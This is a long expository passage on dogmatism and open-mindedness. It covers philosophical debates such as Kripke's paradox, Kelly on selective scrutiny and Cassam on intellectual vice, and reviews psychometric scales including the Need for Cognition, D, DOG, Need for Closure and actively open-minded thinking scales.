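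A driver who resolved to ignore Doug would avoid 99 false alarms but miss 50 towings. Kripke's argument leaves out those 50 cases because it covers only drivers who know where their car is, and nobody can know that a car is somewhere it isn't. But a driver whose car has been towed feels just as sure as the others and would follow the same policy. This is a reason to base such decisions on probabilities rather than knowledge. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, considers answers of this kind the best so far but an overreaction. The answer still seems sound for judging people like Ruth, because if we allow people who know something to ignore contrary evidence, people who only think they know it will do the same.

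Weak evidence is a further difficulty for Harman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of a run of heads from a coin that someone knows to be fair. Suppose they put the odds at a million to one that the coin is fair rather than double-headed. Five heads in a row bring the odds down to about 31,000 to one, so they still know the coin is fair, and Harman's reply gives them no reason to take the run into account. After four such runs the odds should be about even, but someone who had dismissed each run as misleading would still put them at a million to one.

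Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, object that on Harman's view people can still know in advance that all future counter-evidence is misleading. They think this makes knowledge invulnerable until it is lost. They also think Sorensen's reply works only when the person would hear about the evidence. In an example from John Hawthorne, a football fan reads in *The Times*, correctly, that Manchester United won. Unknown to the fan, *The Guardian* has printed the wrong result. By closure, the fan seems to know that if *The Guardian* reports a different result, it has made a mistake. Most people would deny that anyone can learn this from reading *The Times*. But the fan never sees *The Guardian*, so nothing makes them give up the conditional. Sharon and Spectre suspect that the problem is closure itself.

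*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts the conclusion instead. Its author argues that ignoring evidence against something one really knows may be perfectly rational, if all one wants is to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. The paper also draws out what Kripke meant by a dogmatist, which is a person who has decided not to let counter-evidence influence a belief. Altemeyer's definition, unjustified certainty, picks out different people. The paper imagines Bill, who has to jump from a burning building and half believes that he has the nerve. He refuses to think about the height in case he loses the belief. Bill is dogmatic in Kripke's sense, but he is far from certain, and he has an excellent reason. (In the theory of perception "dogmatism" names an unrelated view, James Pryor's account of how experience justifies belief, which Wright (2007) examines in *The Perils of Dogmatism*.)

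### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Few people dismiss evidence as bluntly as Kripke's dogmatist. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Kelly points out that the participants in Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty experiment gave more attention to the study that challenged their view than to the one that supported it, and that their criticisms of the challenging study were largely fair. This matters for need for cognition because closer scrutiny is effortful thinking.

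Kelly asks whether such scrutiny is any better than dogmatism. He imagines two versions of Cebes, a companion of Socrates who doubts that the soul is immortal, and has Socrates offer each an argument for immortality. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and he thinks no more about it. The second also expects a flaw, so he examines the argument unusually closely and finds a word that changes its meaning halfway through. Both men keep their belief, and both would have lost it if they had started out neutral. But the second has a reason for rejecting the argument that would be just as good if he had wanted it to succeed. Ruth is in the second man's position when she finds a real error in a study.

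Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. A supporter of the death penalty attributes the difference to deterrence and looks no further, while an opponent looks for another cause and may find a plausible one, such as an older population. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person is aware of. Darwin's theory, for example, weakened the case for a divine designer by offering another explanation of the same facts. The supporter and the opponent may therefore both be reasonable in drawing different conclusions from the same figures.

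Kelly insists that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what a person ought to believe. Kripke's dogmatist violates this principle by siding with whichever of two equally reliable experts they hear first. Kelly makes the same objection to Lord, Ross and Lepper, who had suggested that people may reasonably discount studies that conflict with a well-founded belief. His principle is compatible with the earlier result that Bayes's rule can require a person to trust a surprising study less. Suppose someone with no opinion reads two studies that look equally good and have opposite results. Under Bayes's rule, the second study lowers their trust in both by the same amount and leaves them undecided, whichever they read first. They would be wrong to lower their trust in only the later study.

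Closer scrutiny also seems to fail the test, because the side a person hears first determines which evidence they later scrutinize. Kelly replies that a person's evidence, in a broad sense, includes the hypotheses they have thought of. Two people who hear the same facts in a different order may think of different hypotheses, and so have different evidence. This saves the principle, but if Kelly stopped there, a clever person could justify almost any belief by choosing what to think hard about.

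Kelly sets two limits on when people may hold on to a belief. An implausible explanation invented to save a belief does not justify keeping it. And people who know that they look harder at hostile evidence should correct for this by being less confident of views they have held for a long time, just as Ruth should correct for her newspaper if she knows that it prints only one side's studies. Suppose Ruth has found serious flaws in three of five hostile studies and has barely checked five friendly ones. Unless she has independent reason to think the friendly ones are better, she should expect about three of them to be flawed too. The better she is at finding flaws, the more her one-sided checking will have distorted her evidence, and the more she needs to correct for it.

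Kelly is more hesitant about the habit itself. Scientists work much harder on results that don't fit their theories than on results that do, and he sees nothing unreasonable in that. He leaves open whether individuals may do the same. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads him as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational, a stronger claim than he made.

### Dogmatism as a vice

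A person may hold a reasonable belief and still have a bad intellectual character. The philosopher Heather Battaly defines closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options, and dogmatism as the kind that concerns beliefs a person already holds. Someone who has no view on a question and refuses to consider one of the possible answers is closed-minded but not dogmatic. If Ruth reads many studies that challenge her belief but no result could make her reconsider it, she is not engaging with them seriously in Battaly's sense.

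In the 3:AM interview *Vices of the Mind, Fake News, Conspiracy Theories, Bullshit etc*, Quassim Cassam defines an intellectual vice as a personal failing that "systematically obstructs the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge" and reflects badly on the person who has it. On this account, dogmatism is a vice because it obstructs knowledge, whatever the dogmatist's motives.

The two accounts agree about most dogmatists. A harder case is someone who happened to grow up with true beliefs and rejects every challenge to them because they can't bear to be wrong. Their stubbornness hasn't deprived them of any knowledge so far, and critics of Cassam conclude that bad motives must count as well. Cassam could answer that the same habit would do harm in most other circumstances. Battaly's approach can accommodate both points, because she distinguishes traits that are vices because of their effects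 from traits that are vices because of the motives behind them. She also holds that closed-mindedness can be a virtue in a hostile environment, for example when a person who knows the truth is surrounded by falsehoods.

### The case for firmness

Nobody can reopen a question every time an awkward fact turns up. An inquiry builds on earlier answers, so a historian who rechecked the date of a treaty whenever a website disputed it would never finish a book about the treaty's effects. Rachel Fraser has suggested that judging a claim true is partly resolving to stop inquiring into it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering more evidence before deciding is the best policy when doing so takes no time or other resources. Gathering evidence usually takes time, so the proof usually doesn't apply.

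Jeremy Fantl goes further in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), arguing that we sometimes shouldn't be open-minded towards an argument, because we know we are right. He thinks an amateur can keep their knowledge even when they can't say what is wrong with the argument against it. Kelly accepts some cases like this, such as that of Zeno's contemporaries, who could not find the error in his proofs that motion is impossible but were right to believe there was one.

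Failing to find a flaw in an argument is stronger evidence that it is sound when the person looking is good at finding flaws. Suppose an amateur misses nine out of ten hidden flaws. Finding no flaw is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed, so it should barely change the amateur's mind. For an expert who misses one flaw in five, finding none is 5 times as likely if the argument is sound. Fantl likewise thinks that amateurs can in some situations be safer from misleading arguments than experts. So Ruth, who is good at finding flaws, has less excuse than Tom for dismissing an argument she can't answer.

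*Being Open-minded about Open-mindedness* lists other cases in which philosophers have defended keeping a closed mind, including towards wartime propaganda and the arguments of racists. Cassam's example is Holocaust denial. He says he is justified in trusting the historian Richard Evans rather than the denier David Irving, and that people who know whom to trust can find the information needed to rebut Irving. Others can check his grounds for holding firm.

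These arguments justify not looking for more evidence, but they do much less to justify giving no weight to evidence a person has already seen. Kelly separates the question of how long to spend on an argument from the question of how confident to be. The first is practical, so having a plane to catch is a good reason to stop, but it has no bearing on how confident the person should be. Someone who stops early should be only as sure as their evidence allows.

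### Whether enjoying thought is a virtue

Cassam's definition covers only vices, but reversing it would make need for cognition a virtue if the trait systematically helped people gain, keep and share knowledge. Experiments would have to test whether it does, and the answer may depend on the subject. Ruth's enjoyment of hard thinking probably helps her learn statistics, where she has no side to defend, but in politics it gives her more ways to protect what she already believes.

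If a virtue requires a good motive, enjoying thinking is not enough, since people can enjoy it without caring whether they reach the truth. Suppose Ruth thinks of an elegant objection to a study and later learns that the objection was mistaken. If she minds, she wanted the truth as well as the exercise, but if she is just as pleased with the objection as before, her enjoyment was not aimed at truth and, on this view, is not an intellectual virtue.

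Even so, an objection is no weaker because the person who found it had a motive other than truth. Robert Nozick openly looked for flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted to conclude that we have it. Kelly concludes that any real flaw Nozick found would count just as much as if someone hoping for the opposite had found it. But a person with such a motive leaves other arguments unexamined. Tom, who takes no pleasure in thinking, did want to know whether antibiotics would cure his cold, so he meets the test of motive on that question, perhaps better than Ruth does on tax policy.

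## The questionnaire that measures need for cognition

To find out whether people like Ruth reason better than people like Tom, most researchers tell them apart with the Need for Cognition Scale, which Cacioppo and Petty published in 1982, or one of its shorter versions.

### Four studies in 1982

Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements about thinking and gave them to two groups they expected to differ, university faculty and assembly-line workers. They threw out statements that were ambiguous or irrelevant or that didn't fit with the others, and kept the 34 that best separated the two groups. A factor analysis of these 34 found one major factor.

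Choosing items this way ties the scale to how people live, which many questionnaires don't do. However, professors and assembly-line workers also differ in education, vocabulary, income and how often they have been told they are intelligent. Professors might agree with an item because they enjoy thinking or because they are confident that they are good at it, and the comparison can't show which.

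The second study in *The need for cognition* used 400 undergraduates, who were much more alike than the participants in the first. The single factor appeared again, and scores were only weakly related to cognitive style and unrelated to test anxiety. In the third study, 104 people filled in the scale along with measures of dogmatism and social desirability, and reported their scores on the American College Test (ACT), a university entrance exam. Need for cognition had a weak negative correlation with dogmatism and was unrelated to social desirability, the habit of giving answers that make one look good, such as claiming always to be a good listener. *Evaluative feedback and the need for cognition* (Roufail, 1992) gives the correlation between need for cognition and ACT scores as .39, so the two measures shared about 15 percent of their variance.

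In Cacioppo and Petty's last study, participants did a dull number-circling task in either a simple or a more complex version. On average, they rated the two versions as equally unappealing. But people with high need for cognition scores tended to prefer the complex version and people with low scores the simple one, so their preferences cancelled out in the average. High scorers also tended to criticize the experimenter less afterwards. This is better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires because participants were reacting to something they had just done. However, the scale predicted only how much people said they liked a task, not how hard or how well they worked at it.

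### What the items cover

Most researchers now use an 18-item version. Wabash National Study's *The Need for Cognition Scale* describes the original scoring, in which each answer counts from −4 to +4, so totals run from −72 to 72. Most items are about liking difficult tasks, getting satisfaction from long thought, or thinking more than a situation requires. Ruth would agree with "I find satisfaction in deliberating hard and for long hours". Tom would agree with "I only think as hard as I have to", which lowers his score.

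None of the 18 items asks what a person does with evidence against their own beliefs. The closest is probably "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", where disagreeing raises the score. Ruth could honestly disagree because she loves learning new statistical techniques, even if she then uses them only on studies that count against tax cuts.

Cacioppo and Petty set out to measure something else, so leaving out items about changing one's mind isn't a fault in the scale. The omission also helps researchers studying dogmatism. If the scale included such items, it would correlate negatively with dogmatism partly because the two questionnaires had overlapping content. Without them, any correlation reflects how the two traits are related in people rather than this overlap.

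### Shorter versions

In *The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (1984), Cacioppo, Petty and Kao shortened the scale from 34 items to 18 by keeping those most strongly related to the main factor. Scores on the two versions correlate at .95, partly because all 18 items also appear in the longer one.

Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, cut it again to six. They gave the 18 items to 821 Americans and 476 Britons and looked for items that discriminate well, meaning that a small difference in the trait makes a large difference to the answer. The six best items in both countries concern:

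- preferring complex problems to simple ones;
- liking responsibility for situations that need a lot of thought;
- finding thinking fun;
- choosing a mental challenge over something that requires little thought;
- enjoying tasks that call for new solutions;
- preferring a difficult intellectual task to one that is fairly important but needs little thought.

British participants took 43 seconds on average to answer the six items, compared with 115 seconds for all 18. Reliability (alpha) fell only slightly, from .94 to .90 in the American sample and from .91 to .86 in the British one. The loss was small because alpha depends on how strongly the items correlate as well as how many there are. Among the Americans, the six items correlated with each other at .60 on average, which gives an alpha of .90. The twelve discarded items correlated at only .41, so it took all twelve to reach about the same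 reliability.

Items that correlate strongly tend to resemble each other, so a short scale can become more consistent by becoming narrower. The discarded items include those about abstract thought, long deliberation and new ways to think, and the remaining six mostly measure a liking for hard problems. This narrowing seems to matter little in practice. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues compared how the six-item and 18-item versions correlated with 20 other measures, such as personal values and attitudes to emotion, and the correlations never differed by more than .06. After correction for shared items, scores on the two versions correlated at .85 in the United States and .77 in Britain.

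Another drawback of the six-item version is that only two of its items are reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who strongly agrees with every item averages 3, the midpoint, on the 18-item version but 3.67 on the six-item version. On the shorter version, a habit of agreeing will therefore look like a mild enjoyment of thinking.

The Wabash National Study advises researchers to use only the complete 34-item or 18-item version. That advice is probably too strict for a carefully tested short form, but there are good reasons for it. One large replication project used an unvalidated set of six items and failed to reproduce a well-known effect of need for cognition on persuasion. Critics then obtained the effect with all 18 items. *Science vs. Conspiracy Theory about COVID-19* used a four-item German version and found a reliability of only .42, which implies an average correlation of about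 .15 between items. But in an earlier study, people's scores on those four items had correlated at .78 between one sitting and the next. Four items can correlate weakly with one another and still give a fairly stable total if they cover different parts of a trait.

### One trait or two

Researchers disagree about whether the 18 items measure a single trait. Aquino, Picconi and Alparone (2018), in *Validation of the Italian version of the Need for Cognition Scale*, gave a translation to 508 students. They split the sample at random, looked for factors in one half and checked the result in the other. Sixteen items formed two correlated factors, which they called approach and avoidance, with reliabilities of .79 and .77. The other two items, one about relying on thought to get to the top and one about feeling relief instead of satisfaction after mental effort, fitted neither factor well.

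On this view, enjoying thought and avoiding it are separate motives, and a person can have both. Someone might spend every evening on chess problems but put off any decision that needs careful thought. Aquino and colleagues also point out that finding one dominant factor, as Cacioppo and Petty did, doesn't rule out a second. If two groups of items are correlated, the first factor will reflect what they have in common, and the second may become clear only in a further step of the analysis.

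All the approach items are worded positively and all the avoidance items are reversed, so careless reading or a habit of agreeing could produce the same split. In the data pooled in *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization*, a single factor fitted badly, and two factors, which correlated at .59, divided the items almost perfectly by their wording. Schroeders and colleagues preferred their one-trait model partly because they didn't think the two factors represented different things.

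The content of the reversed items supports them. Only one of the nine is explicitly about avoiding situations that call for thought. Others, such as the one denying that thinking is fun, describe a lack of enjoyment. If approach and avoidance were the real division, a lack of enjoyment should count as low approach, and these statements should group with the positive items. Instead, they group with the other reversed ones.

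Experiments that change the wording don't settle whether wording causes the split between positive and reversed items. Zhang, Noor and Savalei rewrote the scale in 2016 so that all the items were positive or all were reversed, and both versions came closer to measuring one factor. We would expect this if wording caused the split. But changing "I avoid hard thinking" to "I look for hard thinking" also turns a statement about avoidance into one about approach, so we would expect the same result if approach and avoidance were two separate motives.

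The best evidence for two motives comes from a French version of the scale, on which only the avoidance items predicted academic success. If those items differed from the rest only because of careless answers, they should have predicted success less well than the others. But disagreeing with a negative statement takes careful reading, so the reversed items may have predicted success because they partly measure reading skill, which helps students get good marks.

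Current evidence seems to favor one trait plus an effect of wording. The dispute matters more for anyone who scores the two halves separately and treats the difference as one of motivation than for someone who adds up all 18 answers, because the tendency to agree largely cancels out in the total.

### How stable the scores are

Two years after the scale appeared, a reviewer named Heesacker praised its construction but noted that the evidence for its stability over time was indirect. People classed as high or low scorers still behaved differently eight weeks later, but that didn't show how much their scores had changed.

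Direct evidence came later, from a sample of 5,004 adults aged 18 to 99. Some of them took the 18-item version twice, on average nearly three years apart, and their two scores correlated at about .76. At that correlation, roughly 77 percent of people who scored in the upper half the first time would do so again. Some of the change in scores is measurement error, since even on a scale with a reliability of .90, not everyone would get the same score twice.

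Scores are less stable in young people. *Becoming a “Hungry Mind”* cites a correlation of .56 over one year among primary-school children who were about eight at the start, and .59 over two and a half years among adolescents who were about sixteen. These correlations measure whether people keep their position relative to others of the same age, so they would stay the same if every child came to enjoy thinking a little less each year.

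### Need for cognition and intelligence

The correlation of .39 with ACT scores could mean that the scale partly measures intelligence, though later studies mostly found a weaker relation. According to Roufail, three studies that used a test of verbal intelligence reported correlations of .15, .21 and .32. In the sample of 5,004 adults, the relation between need for cognition and estimated IQ was equivalent to a correlation of about .36 after adjusting for age. At that correlation, if both traits followed a bell curve, about 62 percent of people in the upper half on need for cognition would also be in the upper half on intelligence.

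Cacioppo, Petty and their colleagues checked whether intelligence could explain why high scorers remembered more of the arguments in a message. People with high verbal intelligence did remember more, but need for cognition explained some of the differences in recall that intelligence did not. Its effects on how people processed the message also remained after the researchers adjusted for intelligence, as we would expect if motivation has an effect of its own.

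Need for cognition and ability differ even more clearly in how they relate to age. Among the 5,004 adults, age correlated at −.60 with mental speed, −.44 with reasoning and −.41 with memory, but only −.06 with need for cognition. Older people did worse on the tests but said they liked thinking nearly as much as younger people did. The comparison is slightly uncertain because people may judge themselves against others their own age. An eighty-year-old and a twenty-year-old who both say they prefer complex problems may also have very different problems in mind.

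People who enjoy thinking don't reliably get better grades either. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* cites earlier work linking need for cognition to higher grades, but *Need For Cognition And Motivation Differentially Contribute To Student Performance* (2017) found that among 422 students, it was related to scores on two university entrance exams but not to grades. Grades were related to the motivation to achieve. Perhaps good grades depend more on doing the assigned work than on enjoying it, and some people who love thinking prefer to choose their own subjects.

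### What people can report about themselves

People rate themselves on the scale, and some may exaggerate to seem thoughtful. Cacioppo and Petty found no relation between scores and social desirability, and the study of 5,004 adults found almost none, but Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of .23 among 221 Americans. The temptation to exaggerate is probably weak in an anonymous survey and stronger when the answers affect a job or a university place.

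People can change their scores when they try. In *Challenging response latencies in faking detection*, participants completed a 16-item German version under normal conditions and then again in a session that included instructions to fake. The average fell from 15.7 to 5.6, on a scale from −48 to 48, and the scores became much more spread out. Reliability (alpha) rose from .85 to .98. Someone pretending to love or hate thinking will give the same kind of answer to every item, so the answers are more consistent than honest ones. A high alpha is therefore not evidence that people answered honestly.

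Honest answers can reflect confidence as well as enjoyment. Few people would want to be responsible for situations that need a lot of thought, or to rely on thought to reach the top, if they expected to do it badly. Roufail describes research in which high scorers were more confident than others about intellectual matters but not about money. Low scorers were more anxious about tests, grades and performing in front of people, but not about physical harm. These results don't fit well with the 1982 finding that need for cognition was unrelated to test anxiety. In the sample of 5,004 adults, people who rated their own memory and thinking more highly tended to score higher on need for cognition.

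Roufail's own experiment tested whether feedback could influence the trait. Students produced arguments about a campus issue, received an evaluation of their work and later filled in the scale again. The evaluation affected students with high initial scores less than those with low ones. If an evaluation from a stranger can change how much some people say they like thinking, their answers probably depend partly on how competent they feel. Or the evaluation may have changed how much they enjoy thinking, since most people like an activity more when it goes well. The scale can't distinguish between these explanations because it records only people's answers.

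A person can enjoy thinking and feel confident about it without doing it well. The Wabash National Study describes high scorers as likely to be able to sort the important from the irrelevant, but no item tests whether they can. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues compared six-item scores with the cognitive reflection test, which consists of three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the test-taker has to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five. The correlation with need for cognition was .26, or about 7 percent of the variance. People who enjoy thinking are somewhat more likely to check an answer that comes to mind easily, but many of them don't. People also have no stake in the answers to these problems,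 so even a perfect score would not show that a person checks the answers they want to be true.

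## Questionnaires that measure dogmatism and open-mindedness

To measure how people respond to evidence against their own beliefs, psychologists mainly use two dogmatism scales, the Need for Closure Scale, and several scales of actively open-minded thinking. Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for such evidence and weigh it. The Need for Cognition Scale has no items about how people respond to this kind of evidence.

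### Rokeach's D scale

The usual form of Rokeach's Dogmatism Scale, or D scale, has 40 statements. People rate each one from −3, "I disagree very much", to +3, "I agree very much", with no neutral option. UBC Sauder's *Dogmatism Scale* gives as an example the statement that people naturally know the ideas they believe in much better than the ideas they oppose. This fits Rokeach's theory that people with closed minds avoid engaging with the doctrines they reject. But it is also true of most people, and someone could agree with it while wishing it weren't true.

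Rokeach worded every item so that agreement counts as dogmatic. Someone who mildly agrees with whatever they read will score +40 on a scale from −120 to 120, and will look fairly dogmatic whatever they believe. This habit also makes the items correlate, because people who have it will agree with all of them. So even the low average correlation of .10 between the items may partly reflect the habit of agreeing.

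The obvious way to correct for a habit of agreeing is to add statements that an open-minded person would accept. If both kinds of statement measured one trait, people who accepted the dogmatic ones would reject the open-minded ones, and the two sets of answers would have a strong negative correlation. Researchers in Australia found a correlation of only −.38 among 117 trainee teachers and, with another version, −.27 in a general sample. A habit of agreeing weakens this correlation because it leads people to accept both kinds of statement. The low correlations therefore don't prove that there is no underlying trait, but they suggest that the habit has a large effect on scores.

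The D scale also seems to measure several things. *Dogmatism, Dogmatism Factors, and Liberalism-Conservatism* describes six factors in samples of American students and parents, with only low positive correlations between them. One factor, belief in one truth, is close to what Altemeyer later meant by dogmatism. Two people can get the same total when one scores high on that factor and the other on the rest.

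The entry *Dogmatism* in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* describes a longer form with 66 items. *Dogmatism and Happiness* used this form with 180 people in Iran and reports a reliability of about .71. If that figure is alpha, the average correlation between items is only about .04.

Rokeach wanted a scale that would work for any set of beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether the D scale does. Three studies between 1969 and 1984 tested it for political bias; one found none and two found a conservative bias. More recently, a team led by Lucian Conway changed the topics of the items, and people on the left then scored as more closed-minded, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Earlier reviews of dozens of studies had found more closed-mindedness on the right, and some of that difference may come from the choice of topics.

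### Altemeyer's DOG scale

Altemeyer's replacement, the DOG scale, has 20 scored items. Ten express certainty, such as "My opinions are right and will stand the test of time". The other ten are reverse-scored and express doubt or flexibility, such as "The people who disagree with me may well turn out to be right". Totals run from 20 to 180, with a midpoint of 100. The average among 781 students in Manitoba was 78. *Psychosocial Determinants of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* reports a reliability of .93, slightly above the .90 that Altemeyer found.

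In 1994 Altemeyer compared the DOG and D scales. Students filled in both and said how far they had questioned their family's religion, whether they had consulted sources that might disprove it, whether they had doubts now, and whether strong contrary evidence would change their minds. People with high DOG scores reported less of all four, with correlations from −.20 to −.51. The D scale had only one significant correlation, and it was the opposite of what a dogmatism scale should show, since high scorers had questioned their religion slightly more. The comparison slightly favors the DOG scale because the question about strong evidence nearly repeats some of its items, but that can't explain the other three results.

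In another study, students who were hostile to homosexuals learned of evidence that sexual orientation is partly biological. Those with low DOG scores became much more tolerant, while equally hostile students with high scores did not change. Altemeyer interprets the high scorers' response as clinging to an attitude that the evidence had undermined. That interpretation is open to doubt, since a person could accept the biology and deny that it bears on how to judge homosexuality.

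Altemeyer's 2002 study used a claim that evidence could contradict more directly. Of the 781 students, 113 said that God chose every word of the Bible and that it contains no errors, contradictions or inconsistencies. Thirty-one of them came to a second session, where they read the four Gospel accounts of the resurrection side by side, then a paragraph pointing out that the accounts differ on details such as who went to the tomb, how many angels were there and whether there was an earthquake.

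Seventeen of the 31 still said that there were no contradictions. Their most common explanation was that the evangelists were like witnesses who see a car accident from different positions. As Altemeyer points out, this explains the contradictions without removing them. The other fourteen now accepted that there were mistakes, either in translation or in the evangelists' memory of details. The average DOG score was 133.5 in the first group and 114.5 in the second. Given these averages and the spread of scores, a randomly chosen student from the first group would outscore one from the second about 70 percent of the time.

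The study is useful evidence because the DOG scale predicted what people did with a text in front of them. The scale also separated the two groups better than scales of right-wing authoritarianism and religious fundamentalism did. But 31 students is a small sample, and a two-sided test would only just reach the usual standard of significance. How often the students went to church also separated the groups slightly better than the DOG scale did. Altemeyer answers that churchgoing would presumably not predict dogmatism about anything else. That is plausible, but testing it would require a study on another subject. Most of the validation studies concern religion because Altemeyer found dogmatic attitudes most easily there.

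Michael Crowson and colleagues later tested the scale independently. They examined its factors, its convergent validity (whether it correlates with measures of similar traits) and its discriminant validity (whether it is still distinct from those measures), and judged all three reasonable.

At least one item seems badly worded. Respondents get a higher dogmatism score if they think it unlikely that they will someday "realize my present ideas about the BIG issues are wrong". This was the only item on which the average Manitoba student came out on the dogmatic side of neutral. But a reasonable person should think this unlikely, because by Bayes's rule anyone who expected to discover that their ideas were wrong should have given them up already. A similar item is only about whether some of the respondent's opinions will probably have changed in twenty years. This avoids the problem, because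 people can be confident of each opinion and still expect a few to be mistaken.

Some researchers prefer a shorter scale. *Mind over matter?*, a study of scientific scepticism and paranormal belief, used an 11-item scale with a reliability of .75. One item is "There is a single correct way to do most things". An electrician might agree with that statement because of what they know about wiring, yet be quite willing to reconsider their politics.

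### The Need for Closure Scale

In Kruglanski's theory, need for closure is the desire for any definite answer. People with a strong need seize on the first answer available and then freeze, holding on to it when new information arrives. Freezing looks much like dogmatism, but the motive is to have an answer rather than to keep a particular one. Tom, who would rather have instructions than a problem to solve, might well score high on need for closure. He could still drop his belief about antibiotics at once, because the pharmacist gave him an equally definite answer to replace it.

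Webster and Kruglanski wrote 42 items on five topics. Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, gives an example of each.

| Topic | What an example item states |
|---|---|
| Order | The respondent likes everything to have its place |
| Predictability | They dislike entering a situation without knowing what to expect |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | They dislike uncertain situations |
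| Closed-mindedness | They seldom consult many opinions before forming a view |
| Decisiveness | They usually see the one best solution to a problem very quickly |

*Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* describes the scale as reliable, with an alpha of .84. Because the scale has 42 items, that alpha requires an average correlation between items of only about .11, hardly more than the D scale's. Kruglanski and Webster intended all five topics to express one motive, so the low correlations were a reason to check whether they do.

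In 1997 Steven Neuberg, Nicole Judice and Stephen West argued that the five topics in Webster and Kruglanski's Need for Closure Scale do not measure a single trait. They found that decisiveness stands apart, while the other four belong together as a preference for structure. Some of the five correlated negatively with each other. Adding them up therefore gives totals that are hard to interpret. Someone who hates uncertainty but agonises over every choice can get the same score as someone who doesn't mind uncertainty and decides quickly. Neuberg and colleagues also complained that the scale was hard to distinguish from the existing Personal Need for Structure Scale, which is not surprising, since Webster and Kruglanski had taken some of their items from it.

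The critics also suggested that the two factors might correspond to the two parts of Kruglanski's theory, decisiveness to seizing and preference for structure to freezing. Kruglanski, Nadir Atash and colleagues (1997) rejected this as speculation in *Psychological Theory Testing Versus Psychometric Nay-Saying*. Later evidence, though, has mostly contradicted their position on the number of factors. *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2002), which Kruglanski co-authored, tested 340 Poles, 623 Flemish Belgians and 429 Koreans and supported two factors over one. Roets more cautiously considers both models viable given the studies up to then, but notes that decisiveness came out separately each time and repeatedly correlated negatively with the other topics.

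Roets's explanation is that the decisiveness items measure ability rather than need. A person who can quickly see the best solution may feel no particular need for a quick answer, while someone who is desperate for an answer may find it very hard to reach one. Roets therefore wrote new items about wanting to decide quickly. *Separating ability from need* (2007) reports that the new items predicted how people seized on answers even after allowing for ability, while the old ones did not. If that is right, Neuberg and colleagues had found a real fault in the questionnaire but not in the idea of a single motive.

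Even a repaired scale would measure dogmatism only indirectly. The closed-mindedness item in the table is about consulting other people before forming a view, and Ruth, who reads everything about tax policy, could honestly say it doesn't describe her. The item doesn't cover how she responds to a contrary study once her view is settled.

### How researchers purified the scales of open-mindedness

The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced the idea of actively open-minded thinking in 1985. Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale to measure it in 1997. They wrote some of the items themselves, including "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues", and took others from existing questionnaires on dogmatism, absolute and categorical thinking, and openness to experience. In 1999 Stanovich and colleagues added nine items about whether people treat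 their beliefs as part of who they are, and by 2007 the scale had 41 items.

A scale assembled like this is awkward for studying how open-mindedness relates to dogmatism or need for cognition, because its items overlap with measures of both. Stanovich and Toplak themselves call the old version a "conceptual amalgam".

For a 30-item version, the researchers removed the items on dogmatism, absolutism and categorical thinking. These traits tend to accompany a lack of open-mindedness but do not define it. A person who classifies everyone as friend or enemy, for example, may still give proper weight to a study that contradicts their views. The researchers also removed the items on intellectual interests, such as one about enjoying "mind-twister" puzzles, because these fitted need for cognition better. They also removed the items on values, since some rewarded progressive opinions, and added a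 few about wanting good reasons for one's actions.

Removing these items seems to have done little harm to the scale. Annika Svedholm-Häkkinen and Marjaana Lindeman found four factors in the 41-item version, three of which consisted largely of the kinds of items that Stanovich's group dropped. The fourth, which they called fact resistance, contained mainly items about revising beliefs. It was the main correlate of superstition and trust in alternative medicine, while the other three were only weakly related to them. The 30-item version correlated with all 20 parts of a long test of rational thinking, and for 17 of them it improved prediction beyond cognitive ability alone.

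In 2023 Stanovich and Toplak recommended a scale of 13 items, which people rate from 1 to 6. Twelve came from the 30-item version, several of them reworded. High scorers agree that "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions" and disagree that "Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom". Stanovich and Toplak estimated a reliability of .84 from earlier data on those twelve items, which implies an average correlation between items of about .30, the same as for Altemeyer's DOG items. Eight of the thirteen items are reversed, so someone who strongly agreed with everything would average 2.9, below the midpoint of 3.5, and a habit of agreeing would look like slight closed-mindedness.

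### The problem with the word "belief"

Stanovich and Toplak changed the wording because of surprisingly strong negative correlations between open-mindedness and measures of religiosity. Other researchers, using short scales of seven or eight items, had found correlations between −.58 and −.70. In more than a dozen studies with longer scales, Stanovich's group had consistently found correlations between −.25 and −.40.

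The difference is larger than it may look, because if two scales each have a reliability of .70, a correlation of −.70 between them corresponds to a correlation of −1 between the traits. Researchers would then have to conclude that being religious and being closed-minded are the same thing.

Stanovich and Toplak traced the difference to the items about revising beliefs, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". These made up between half and 71 percent of the short scales, but only 24 to 30 percent of the longer ones. The items don't specify a belief, so respondents have to think of one themselves. A religious person is likely to think of their faith, which they would find very hard to give up. A secular person may think of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, and readily agree. That secular person might hesitate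 if the item asked about their vote against Donald Trump in 2020. Only the religious person's answer therefore reflects their deepest convictions, though both may be equally attached to theirs.

Stanovich and Toplak admit that this never occurred to them when they wrote the items, and that everyone who worked on the items was secular. They think they would have noticed it sooner if the correlations had been in the opposite direction.

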